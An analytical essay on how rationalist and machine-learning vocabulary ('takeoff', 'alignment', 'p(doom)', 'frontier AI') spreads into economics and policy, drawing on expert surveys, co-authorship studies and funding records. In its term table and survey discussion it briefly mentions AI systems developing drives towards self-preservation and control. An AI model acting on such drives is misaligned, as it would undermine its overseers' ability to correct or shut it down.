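Philosophers of science discuss deep borrowing under the name "scientific imperialism". In the edited volume *Scientific Imperialism*, Mäki, Walsh and Fernández Pinto use the term for one discipline's incursion into another's traditional domain. Economics is the discipline most often accused of this. Economists such as Gary Becker applied their model of rational choice to crime, marriage and racial discrimination, which other social scientists regarded as their own subjects.

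Such expansion is not obviously wrong, since scientists value theories that explain many things with few assumptions. Dupré (1994), in *Against Scientific Imperialism*, distinguishes two ways of unifying science. Vertical unity would reduce biology to chemistry and chemistry to physics, and philosophers had already criticised it heavily. Horizontal unity would join different theories about things at the same level, and most philosophers still thought it an important goal. Dupré thinks the most pressing questions about horizontal unity arise in the study of human behaviour.

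Clarke and Walsh (2009), in *Scientific imperialism and the proper relations between the sciences*, reply that Dupré does not justify his condemnation of imperialism. They suggest two possible grounds. Colonisation might prevent progress that a discipline would otherwise have made, or it might stop the discipline's members from expressing values important to them. Clarke and Walsh consider the second danger most pressing in the human sciences.

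Kidd (2013), in *Historical Contingency and the Impact of Scientific Imperialism*, rejects the argument about progress because he accepts neither of its assumptions: that each discipline has a natural course of development, and that this course is the best one available. If economists had never written about crime, criminology would have developed differently, but nobody knows whether it would have been better. This objection applies less to the argument about values. A historian can notice that colleagues have stopped doing something they used to care about, such as explaining the circumstances in which a technology spread, without imagining an alternative past.

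Mäki, in his own article on *Scientific Imperialism*, finds Dupré too conservative and disputes Clarke and Walsh's appeals to blocked progress and cultural values. He distinguishes imperialism of scope, style and standing. Roughly, a discipline expands in scope when it explains things that another discipline used to explain, in style when its methods and standards spread to another discipline, and in standing when it gains prestige or resources at another's expense. In his account, any of these can be acceptable if it meets constraints on what the expanding theory assumes to exist, how well the evidence supports it, which values it serves and how institutions are involved. He admits that this is difficult to judge in practice.

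Two other works offer simpler advice. Amadae (2017), in *Economics Imperialism Reconsidered*, uses Mäki's earlier distinction between good and bad imperialism, in which expansion is good when it explains more phenomena with greater economy and bad only when the methods of economics spread without that gain in understanding. *Scientific imperialism, pluralism, and folk morality* recommends judging each expansion by its consequences for knowledge and values, without looking for general boundaries between disciplines.

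These tests matter more for borrowed standards of proof than for borrowed words. A word cannot unify anything on its own, and a historian who calls old predictions about electrification "timelines" explains nothing new but does the discipline little harm. A new standard of proof can do more good and more damage. If forecasters' trend lines predicted the past effects of electricity and computers better than historians' case studies did, and with fewer assumptions, historians would have good reason to adopt them, and a complaint about imperialism would be weak. The complaint would be much stronger if historians adopted trend lines because funders and readers preferred them, without any gain in understanding. Economists who write about AI are in an unfamiliar position, because other people may now be entering their domain.

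### Is a shared vocabulary merely convenient?

Some people who use the common terms of the AI debate will find all this overblown. They might say that "compute" and "timelines" save time and commit nobody to anything. There is good evidence that people can cooperate while agreeing on very little of what their words mean.

Zeitlyn (2026) discusses the case of silent trade in *Trading Zones Between Thick and Thin*. One party leaves goods in a neutral place, and the other sets its own goods beside them. They adjust the piles without meeting until both are satisfied, and then each takes what the other has left. Anthropologists have reported the practice in West Africa and between hunter-gatherers and neighbouring farmers, sometimes in hostile settings. Zeitlyn grants that even silent traders must share some idea of exchange, but beyond that each side may understand the transaction quite differently.

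People who talk can also agree on a plan without settling their deeper differences. In *Trading Plans* (2013), Galison describes duck hunters and conservationists who worked together to save a wetland near New York City from developers. They disagreed about hunting and about what nature is for, but they agreed on how to maintain the land so that ducks and fish could flourish.

Zeitlyn mentions an academic practice closer to the AI debate, the "adversarial collaboration" promoted by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Opponents design an experiment or analyse results together while keeping their own theories. A forecaster who expects a fast takeoff and an economist who does not could do the same. They would need a few shared terms to describe the test, but neither would have to accept the other's view of AI.

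One objection to adopting shared terms for convenience is that they can hide disagreement. Zeitlyn cites João Pina-Cabral's research on Macao, where Portuguese and Chinese residents dealt with one another for centuries. Throughout that time they disagreed about serious matters, including whether paying money for a child was a form of slavery and what made a child the child of particular parents. Each side thought it knew what was going on. Their smooth dealings masked the disagreement, so neither side changed its views.

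Learning a vocabulary for a limited purpose can also have lasting effects. Schwinger learned to talk like an engineer in order to build radar, and by his own account he thought differently afterwards. A simplified tool can also outlive the theory it came from. Bjorken and Drell suggested that the rules in their textbook for experimenters might become the foundation of the subject, with the theory as a mere "superstructure". Lasting effects do not prove that anyone used pressure, however. The string theorists and geometers met as equals, and Galison says their exchange transformed both fields.

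A term is therefore merely convenient if its users have borrowed nothing else with it, and they can check this by trying to do without the term. If an economist can replace "fast takeoff" with a particular growth rate over a particular number of years and lose nothing, the phrase was only a convenience. If no such replacement keeps the claim intact, the economist has probably also borrowed a question or a picture of what exists. The same check works on agreements. If an economist and a forecaster both expect "human-level AI" by a certain year, each can write down what they would have to observe to say it had arrived. If their answers differ, their agreement is like the one in Macao.

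## How widely machine-learning and rationalist terms have spread

A writer can test a borrowed term by trying to write without it, but judging whether one group's vocabulary dominates a whole debate takes evidence about where the terms came from, how many outsiders understand them, and who chooses the words used to collect expert opinion.

### Where the terms came from

The phrase "intelligence explosion" is more than forty years older than LessWrong. The British statistician I. J. Good used it in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which would set off what the AI debate now calls recursive self-improvement. After that, people would never need to invent anything else, though Good added the condition that the machine remain controllable,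 as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought similar ideas to a wider audience in 1993 with an essay on the "technological singularity".

The phrase "intelligence explosion" has reached people in many fields. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it in the title of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their team includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, the economist Anton Korinek and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites Good alongside an economics working paper on AI and growth.

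Many of the other common terms also have mixed origins.

| Term | Early use | Who took it up |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | Bayesian statistics, Good's own field | Rationalists, then forecasters generally |
| Takeoff | The economist Walt Rostow, writing in 1956 about the start of industrial growth | Rationalists, for the arrival of very capable AI |
| Superintelligence | The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 1998 essay and a 2014 book | AI companies, pollsters and governments |
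| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2004 | Mainly AI safety specialists |
| Instrumental convergence (the tendency of AI systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on) | The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described it in 2008 and Bostrom named it in 2012 | Mainly AI safety specialists |
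| Alignment | The computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky's institute, in the mid-2010s | AI companies and many of their critics |
| Scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) | Machine-learning researchers, 2016 | AI safety specialists |
| Transformative AI | Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, 2016 | Economists |
| p(doom) | LessWrong and neighbouring forums | Journalists and some economists |
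| Frontier AI | AI companies and policy researchers, 2023 | The British government |

"Rationalist vocabulary" is a poor label for where these words came from. "Timelines" is ordinary English, "updating" came from statistics, and economists were writing about "takeoff" half a century before LessWrong existed, although AI forecasters may have borrowed the word from aviation instead. Of the four words most closely tied to the rationalists, only "p(doom)" seems to have originated with them.

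The label better describes how people use the words. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist writers, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs in the "Timelines" section of *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, then lists what might make it come earlier or later. A historian could follow this procedure without using any term from the table and would still be reasoning like a rationalist forecaster.

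Alexander also borrows "diffusion", the economists' word for the spread of a technology through an economy. He defines a "diffusion gap" between AI that could do those jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and he thinks there is an even chance that the gap will last less than ten years. Along with the word, he adopts some of the economists' reasoning, since he accepts that diffusion is very hard and starts from the roughly twenty years that personal computers needed. But he then follows the forecasters' procedure and produces another interval with probabilities attached.

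Economists have borrowed these terms to different degrees. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), has a forecasters' term in its title but reports its model's results in economists' terms, such as GDP, wages and unemployment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) borrows more. It takes the figures for the risk of catastrophe in its scenarios from a list on the website of PauseAI, a campaign group. They range from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky, and the paper describes its inputs as "rough numerical guesses". Economists seldom calibrate a model on the hunches of public figures, so the paper seems to have adopted a standard of proof along with the term "p(doom)".

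### Do AI researchers know the words?

A few titles show that borrowing happens, but not how common it is. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts which terms they knew. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with four safety terms and four machine-learning terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

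| Term | Share who had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |

(Field's abstract gives a starker figure, that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

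These answers are evidence against the idea that rationalist terms dominate machine learning itself. The term with the clearest rationalist origin, coherent extrapolated volition, was the least known, and most respondents could ignore such words without harming their careers. However, part of the pattern comes from the survey's design. Field chose terms of increasing difficulty, and more than 40% of respondents were equally vague about two standard machine-learning concepts. Safety researchers knew less than the others about the harder machine-learning terms, but the sample included only about ten of them, so this could be chance. The results look more like two groups with little contact than like one group dominating the other.

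Some respondents accepted a safety idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Measuring the spread of safety ideas by the spread of safety terms would have missed many of these people.

Field also found that people who knew the terms worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. The cause could equally run the other way, since people who find the risk implausible have little reason to read about it. In a small test within the survey, respondents read one of four passages, three of them warnings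 about technology and one an ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed. A short passage is a weak test, but the result does not support the view that sceptics only need to learn the vocabulary.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove false matches, which left 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. "Ethics" here covers work on fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI systems.

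Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers with whom. They report that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of all possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. When they kept the same network and reassigned the camp labels at random, the figure was 21.5%.

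The gap is real, but some of the paper's language makes it sound wider than it is in the data. Just over half of the authors in the network had used keywords from both lists, which doesn't fit well with a picture of two sealed communities. Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the camps extremely fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lose their role as go-betweens once a hundred prominent people are removed from the network. The same happens in both of their randomised networks, so that result is not specific to safety and ethics.

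Their co-authorship map cannot show which camp borrows from the other, because a paper can adopt another group's terms without having any of its members as an author. They chose co-authorship over citation because citations are a noisy sign of influence. In these conferences the two vocabularies were about the same size, so neither had displaced the other. They suspect that policy documents are less balanced, and the dominant vocabulary may depend on who convened the meeting. In their view, landmark international reports on AI safety have concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not address long-term catastrophe.

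### Who writes the questions

Survey designers have modest power over vocabulary, because respondents have to accept their wording. AI Impacts, a research group with close ties to the rationalist community, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round, which the group carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues. It selected them for this work, not for expertise in economics, history or security. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at such venues.

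The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents in 2016 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and those in the latest round gave it a 50% chance by 2042. AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be automated, and the corresponding date was 2098. That is 56 years later, although machines that can do every task could presumably do every job, and the survey's designers don't know why the gap is so large. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post about the previous round, explains that some participants received one question and some the other, so few of them would have noticed any inconsistency.

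Economists, who have long studied occupations, might well have chosen the occupation wording. If they had designed the survey, its headline date could have been 2098. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all its questions repeat those of 2016 and 2022. The repetition lets readers compare the years fairly, but it also means that researchers were still answering in terms chosen in 2016.

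Other surveys have adopted the group's wording. AI Impacts asks for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest round. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction "or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control". Some replied that nobody knows enough to give an estimate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of hundreds of configurations of commercial chatbots to the exact AI Impacts question. The chatbots' figure matches the researchers' median, possibly because the survey and the many articles about it were in their training data.

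AI researchers answer differently when they choose their own words. In the summer of 2024, a team from University College London's department of science and technology studies surveyed them for *Visions, values, voices* (2025), using an open question about what worried them most. The survey had more than 4,000 respondents in over 90 countries, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3% named existential risk. As Portfolio notes, this doesn't refute AI Impacts' result, since somebody can assign extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about other things. But readers will get a very different idea of what AI researchers think if a journalist quotes only one result rather than the other.

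Some critics have objected to the wording of the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 round because of how it framed the questions. In its *FAQ* on the method, AI Impacts replied that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate the survey's robustness, perhaps partly because its own account of the 2022 round was too brief. The group also found similar response rates in most of the groups it compared. This helps answer the charge that only worried people reply, but it cannot show whether the questions are neutral. The results also don't record refusals like Dietterich's.

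The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, surveys a wider range of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts. Early rounds included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists, along with policy researchers and a separate group of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. A security scholar might qualify as a policy researcher, but the institute does not list historians. The white paper's many co-authors include the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", so sceptics have had at least some say in the project.

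*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers to an unusually exact 2026 question about AGI. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%, and gave 2050 as the likely year if it happens. Someone who thinks "AGI" is a confused idea can still answer by predicting the other panelists' views. This is thin agreement of the kind Galison describes, but the results are easy to misreport. The institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed an error about an earlier question that also asked people to predict the panel's judgement.

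The Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from Playtech, describes a third survey, which the publication Cybernews carried out in October 2026. The definitions explain some of the differences among the results.

| Who answered | What had to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: AI researchers, December 2024 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Even odds by 2042 |
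| AI Impacts: same survey | Machines can fully automate every occupation | Even odds by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
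| Cybernews: 103 researchers, October 2026 | A system can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for | 22% say it already exists |

The samples and dates also differ, so the definitions cannot explain everything. Still, a reader who sees only the word "AGI" cannot tell which of these events an expert had in mind.

The institute's topics, too, often come from the forecasters' side of the debate. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* explains that the institute designed an earlier set of questions around the possibility that AI-driven research will lead to "an explosion of AI capabilities", a modern form of Good's idea. In the 2026 round, it asked all its panelists, including economists, when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert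 eight hours. That is a machine-learning benchmark, and an economist has to learn what it measures to answer the question.

Questions about AI capabilities may miss what experts disagree about. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They found that experts disagreed about the economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

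Researchers can survey experts without asking for a date. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts recruited for their knowledge of AI-related harms. It describes each level of severity in terms of physical injury, damaged infrastructure, lost money, and effects on rights and democracy. A historian or a lawyer could use that scale without learning anything about takeoff. Security officials, however, are now answering questions in which the risk of losing control of advanced AI is prominent, according to Mauro's (2026) summary of a survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers.

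Surveys therefore support the claim that some groups often set the vocabulary of a particular exchange, but they cannot show that the respondents use those terms elsewhere.

### Arguments over "frontier" and "safety"

Some people resist particular words because they think those words determine what governments do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terms and definitions, argues more generally that definitions affect policy agendas and how well laws can be enforced. "Frontier AI" was the central category of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, whereas the European Union built part of its AI Act around "general-purpose AI".

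The usual complaint about "frontier" is that it suggests empty land waiting for settlers, when people already lived on the historical frontier. The category also shifts whenever a company releases a better model, so last year's model can drop out of it without becoming any safer. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges this second problem but still calls "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment. It warns that governance should not focus on those models alone and recommends keeping several terms in use, which people who use "frontier" only for convenience would probably accept.

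In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers. When they wrote, Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models and was planning its summit. Lazar's research group explains the sociotechnical approach as placing the risks of a technical system within the wider social systems it belongs to.

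Lazar and Nelson keep the word "safety" but want to change what it covers. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, doubts that this works. Chen's example is a speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice president, defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Many people applauded, but Chen objects that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

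The word "safety" had other meanings before this dispute. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) points to the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which followed conventional safety science and counted discrimination among the harms to prevent. By this account, Lazar and Nelson were defending an established use of the word against a newer, narrower one.

Others object to the wider meaning of "AI safety". In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, the investor Mike Solana calls the mixing of existential risk with questions of representation in AI-generated images a "purposeful confusion of terms". He has a point about clarity, because a regulator needs different expertise for each problem. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that efforts to prevent harm from AI should be judged on their merits, without arbitrary distinctions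 between kinds of harm. This explains why both problems belong under one heading, but a regulator would still have to divide up the work. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* instead proposes research topics that both sides could pursue.

The disputes over "safety" are evidence of what kind of trading zone this is. In a completed subversive zone, newcomers would use the word in the dominant sense without dispute. Here several groups are contesting its meaning, some successfully. Harris's definition, for example, was much wider than the one rationalist forecasters would have chosen. In 2025 the British government even dropped the word from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which is now the AI Security Institute. But critics who disliked the prevailing agenda still chose to argue under its name, in the year the money arrived. This fits a zone in which other groups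 have adopted one group's word but not yet its meaning.

### What a count of words would have to measure

Field questioned AI experts, and Roytburg and Miller studied AI conferences. Evidence about economics, history or security studies would have to come from journals in those fields, which neither study covers. Different claims about dominance also need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
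|---|---|
| Outsiders know the terms | A familiarity survey like Field's, given to economists, historians and security scholars |
| Outsiders use the terms | A rising share of their papers on AI that contain the terms |
| One group sets the terms in a particular forum | The wording of surveys, summit documents and calls for papers |
| Borrowing runs one way | Few of the outsiders' terms, and few citations of their work, in rationalist and machine-learning texts |
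| Outsiders must use the terms to be heard | Readers who respond to an argument in the terms and ignore the same argument without them |

A word count could settle the second and fourth claims. Researchers could compare writing about AI in economics working papers, *Technology and Culture*, *International Security* and policy institute papers with LessWrong posts and NeurIPS papers. They would need separate lists of rationalist, machine-learning and home-discipline terms, and could adapt Roytburg and Miller's keywords for some of these. Starting around 2005 would include several years of writing from before LessWrong existed.

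Many of the words would produce false matches. Security scholars write about the "alignment" of small states with great powers, and economists call the limit of what a firm can produce its "frontier". In a development journal, "takeoff" probably refers to Rostow's stage of economic growth. Searches of machine-learning papers would have the same problem, since "diffusion" there usually means a method of generating images. Someone would have to read a sample of passages for each term and discard the unrelated uses. They could also record whether the writer defines the term, puts it in quotation marks or uses it without explanation. A shift over the years from quotation marks to unexplained use would be better evidence of adoption than a rising count.

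Testing the last claim in the table requires an experiment, because writers choose their own words. If papers that mention "timelines" get more attention from forecasters, it may be because their subject interests forecasters more. Researchers could take a set of economists' arguments, write each one with and without the forecasters' terms, and send one version at random to each of several hundred people who write about AI forecasting. They would then record who replied and whether the replies addressed the argument. A second group of economists should check beforehand that the two versions make the same claim, and the researchers would have to discard any pair that didn't.

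## Money, jobs and access to models as sources of pressure

Some scholars who write about the future of AI get their salaries, project funding and access to models from a few donors and companies. They may adopt a donor's or an employer's vocabulary even if nobody has convinced them that it is better.

### Coercion, incentive and persuasion

Suppose an economist who used to write about "automation" starts writing about "transformative AI". She may have decided that the new term describes something the old one left out, she may have wanted a grant, or she may have found that she could not get data or a job without using the new term.

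| | Why she adopts the term | What refusing would cost her |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | She thinks it is more accurate | Nothing |
| Incentive | Somebody offers her something extra for it | The extra |
| Coercion | She needs something that only people who use it can get | Something she cannot replace |

How hard it is for an economist to refuse a grant depends on what other funding is available. A grant from one donor among twenty is an incentive, but the same grant from the only donor in the field comes close to coercion, in the broad sense that Collins, Evans and Gorman give the word, because she cannot realistically turn it down. It comes closer still if she already lives on the grant and has to apply for its renewal. Whether she keeps using the term after the money runs out is also informative, since she probably will if she found it useful.

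Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises a typical incentive to the university's faculty, a call for projects titled "Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI", with grants ranging from under $100,000 to more than $1 million. The call separates projects that merely use AI from those that study or prepare for the effects of transformative AI on society. A health economist who wants the money has to decide what "transformative" means to place her work on one side of that line, though she is no worse off than before if she ignores the call.

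Donors can also change a field's vocabulary without changing how anyone in it writes. Suppose two historians apply for the same grant, and the donor picks the one who already writes about "transformative AI", the donor's term. The other goes back to the history of railways. More of the published work on AI then uses the donor's term. Comparing the winner's writing before and after the grant would not reveal this effect, so a study of funding pressure has to include the applicants whom donors turned down.

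### Who pays for research on AI futures

Perhaps the best-known donor to research on AI risk is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It has strong ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025. The sums for AI in the table come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The two sums for forecasting come from Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) and *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*.

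| Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | 2024 |
| The same | $351 million | 2025 |
| The same | $352 million | August 2026 alone |
| The same | Over $1 billion expected | 2026 |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's general work | $10.08 million | Three years, awarded in February 2025 |
| A panel of AI experts who forecast AI progress | $1.07 million | Two years |

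Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a much lower figure, $205 million since January 2024 for groups "navigating transformative AI". (Transformer, a publication about AI, gets most of its funding from Coefficient.) The difference may come from grants that Coefficient does not list. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a set of estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on the listed grants and leaves the total of the others unknown. Outsiders cannot work out from public records what share of the field depends on this one donor.

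The forecasting grants are small compared with the rest, but they probably affect vocabulary more. The donor that introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 also paid for the expert panel, apparently the one whose median forecast for AGI was 2050. It had already commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus in 2019 (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

A donor can pay for a survey without writing its questions, and some of this money has gone to people who doubt the donor's views. In 2023 Open Philanthropy funded a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk and 11 people worried about it, to find out why they disagreed. However, Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider EA community suggested the experts on the worried side, which gave the donor's circle more say over who represented that side than a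 neutral organiser would have allowed. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and only two were specialists.

Other donors include Longview Philanthropy, which according to the *Bulletin* directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. But many of the donors have links to EA, so an applicant who dislikes the vocabulary at one may meet it again at the next. Transformer adds that American federal agencies have little interest in research on alignment, which pushes most organisations in that area towards these donors. An independent alignment researcher therefore risks more by refusing the vocabulary than a professor of economics, whose university pays her salary and who can apply to the bodies that fund the rest of her discipline.

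The clearest example of a term that spread through incentives is "mechanistic interpretability", the name for attempts to explain what an AI model does from its internal workings. According to the publication Transformer, researchers who study language processing have grown frustrated with newcomers, who tend to reinvent existing methods. Some of those researchers adopted the label anyway. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics in the field, explained in 2024 that these researchers did so because students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and "There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the topic's popularity on the leaders of Anthropic and grantmakers close to them. Some of the researchers who adopted the label presumably also found the topic interesting, but Saphra and Wiegreffe's partly joking explanation does not show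 how many.

None of this looks much like an enforced trading zone. An elite in such a zone keeps its expertise to itself, whereas these donors pay people to learn their vocabulary, and the call that Arizona State University advertised was for "new voices". In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to the distant future) and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They trace it through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Their opening example is a computer science student who joins a club out of ethical concern, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student is drawn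 in by company, a purpose or a career at each step, not by threats.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund, which Ahmed and colleagues also mention, comes close to a natural experiment. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to this community through the fund. His exchange soon went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but the community was "still going strong" when they wrote. If money alone had kept people using the community's vocabulary, they should have started to drop the terms. The test is weak because Open Philanthropy kept funding the community.

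A bolder claim appears in the introduction to the journal issue that contains their article. There, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what mainstream computer science publications can say, as Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Roytburg and Miller counted conference papers and found ethics keywords about as common as safety keywords, which suggests that writers can raise the harms of AI freely enough. But Burrell and Metcalf are more concerned with criticism of the industry's own power, which a count of ethics keywords might miss.

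### Does criticism cost a grant?

The best-documented complaint about funding pressure concerns *Democratising Risk* (2021), a paper on existential risk by Cremer and Kemp. They argue that existing approaches to the subject are not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They criticise the most influential one, which they call the techno-utopian approach, for mixing moral values into its analysis of risk. Both were early-career researchers in the community they criticised.

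*Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021), a post published with the paper, describes what happened before publication. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, which reached its 28th version. About half were scholars Cremer and Kemp had chosen because they expected them to disagree. Some reviewers tried to stop the paper from coming out, largely because it might offend funders. Senior scholars said in private that criticising central figures could cut a researcher off from EA money, including Open Philanthropy's. Other members of the community thanked Cremer and Kemp but did not want to be named. Cremer says that she and Kemp "don't know if these concerns are warranted".

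Several funders replied under the post. One prominent member of the movement offered to pay for in-depth criticism of its ideas. Another grantmaker wrote that he would not hold such a paper against its writers or their institutions in any decision he made. A third told Cremer that whoever had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a grantmaking body, wanted to fund critiques.

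These replies make it unlikely that a funder had threatened anyone. They are weaker evidence that the fear was baseless, since a public promise is easy to make and came after publication. Grant records would be better evidence, if they showed how often critics and non-critics with similar publications had their funding renewed. The silent reviewers also behaved as they would have under a real threat. This case fits the typology awkwardly, because authority in an enforced zone comes through institutions, and here no institution had given an order.

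Other commenters thought the hostility had a simpler cause. One called the paper poorly argued, saying that it asserted its case against the techno-utopian approach and skipped the obvious replies. Another wrote that people who keep making bad arguments should eventually lose their funding. That is reasonable, but the people who judge the arguments often share the assumptions under attack, and a funder may mistake an unfamiliar argument for a bad one. Cremer reports that the best predictor of a negative reaction was whether the reviewer identified with EA. Her sample was small and she had a stake in the dispute, so her report is a reason to suspect bias but doesn't establish it.

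### Economists on a company's payroll

Employment gives an organisation more direct control than a grant does, because an employer can decide what its staff publish. The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI. In October 2024 the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economic researchers would move elsewhere in the company, and they went to its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left, saying it had become hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him.

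Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's research team, left in September 2025. In his farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one colleague had also left. Anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing research on job losses and preferred good news, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

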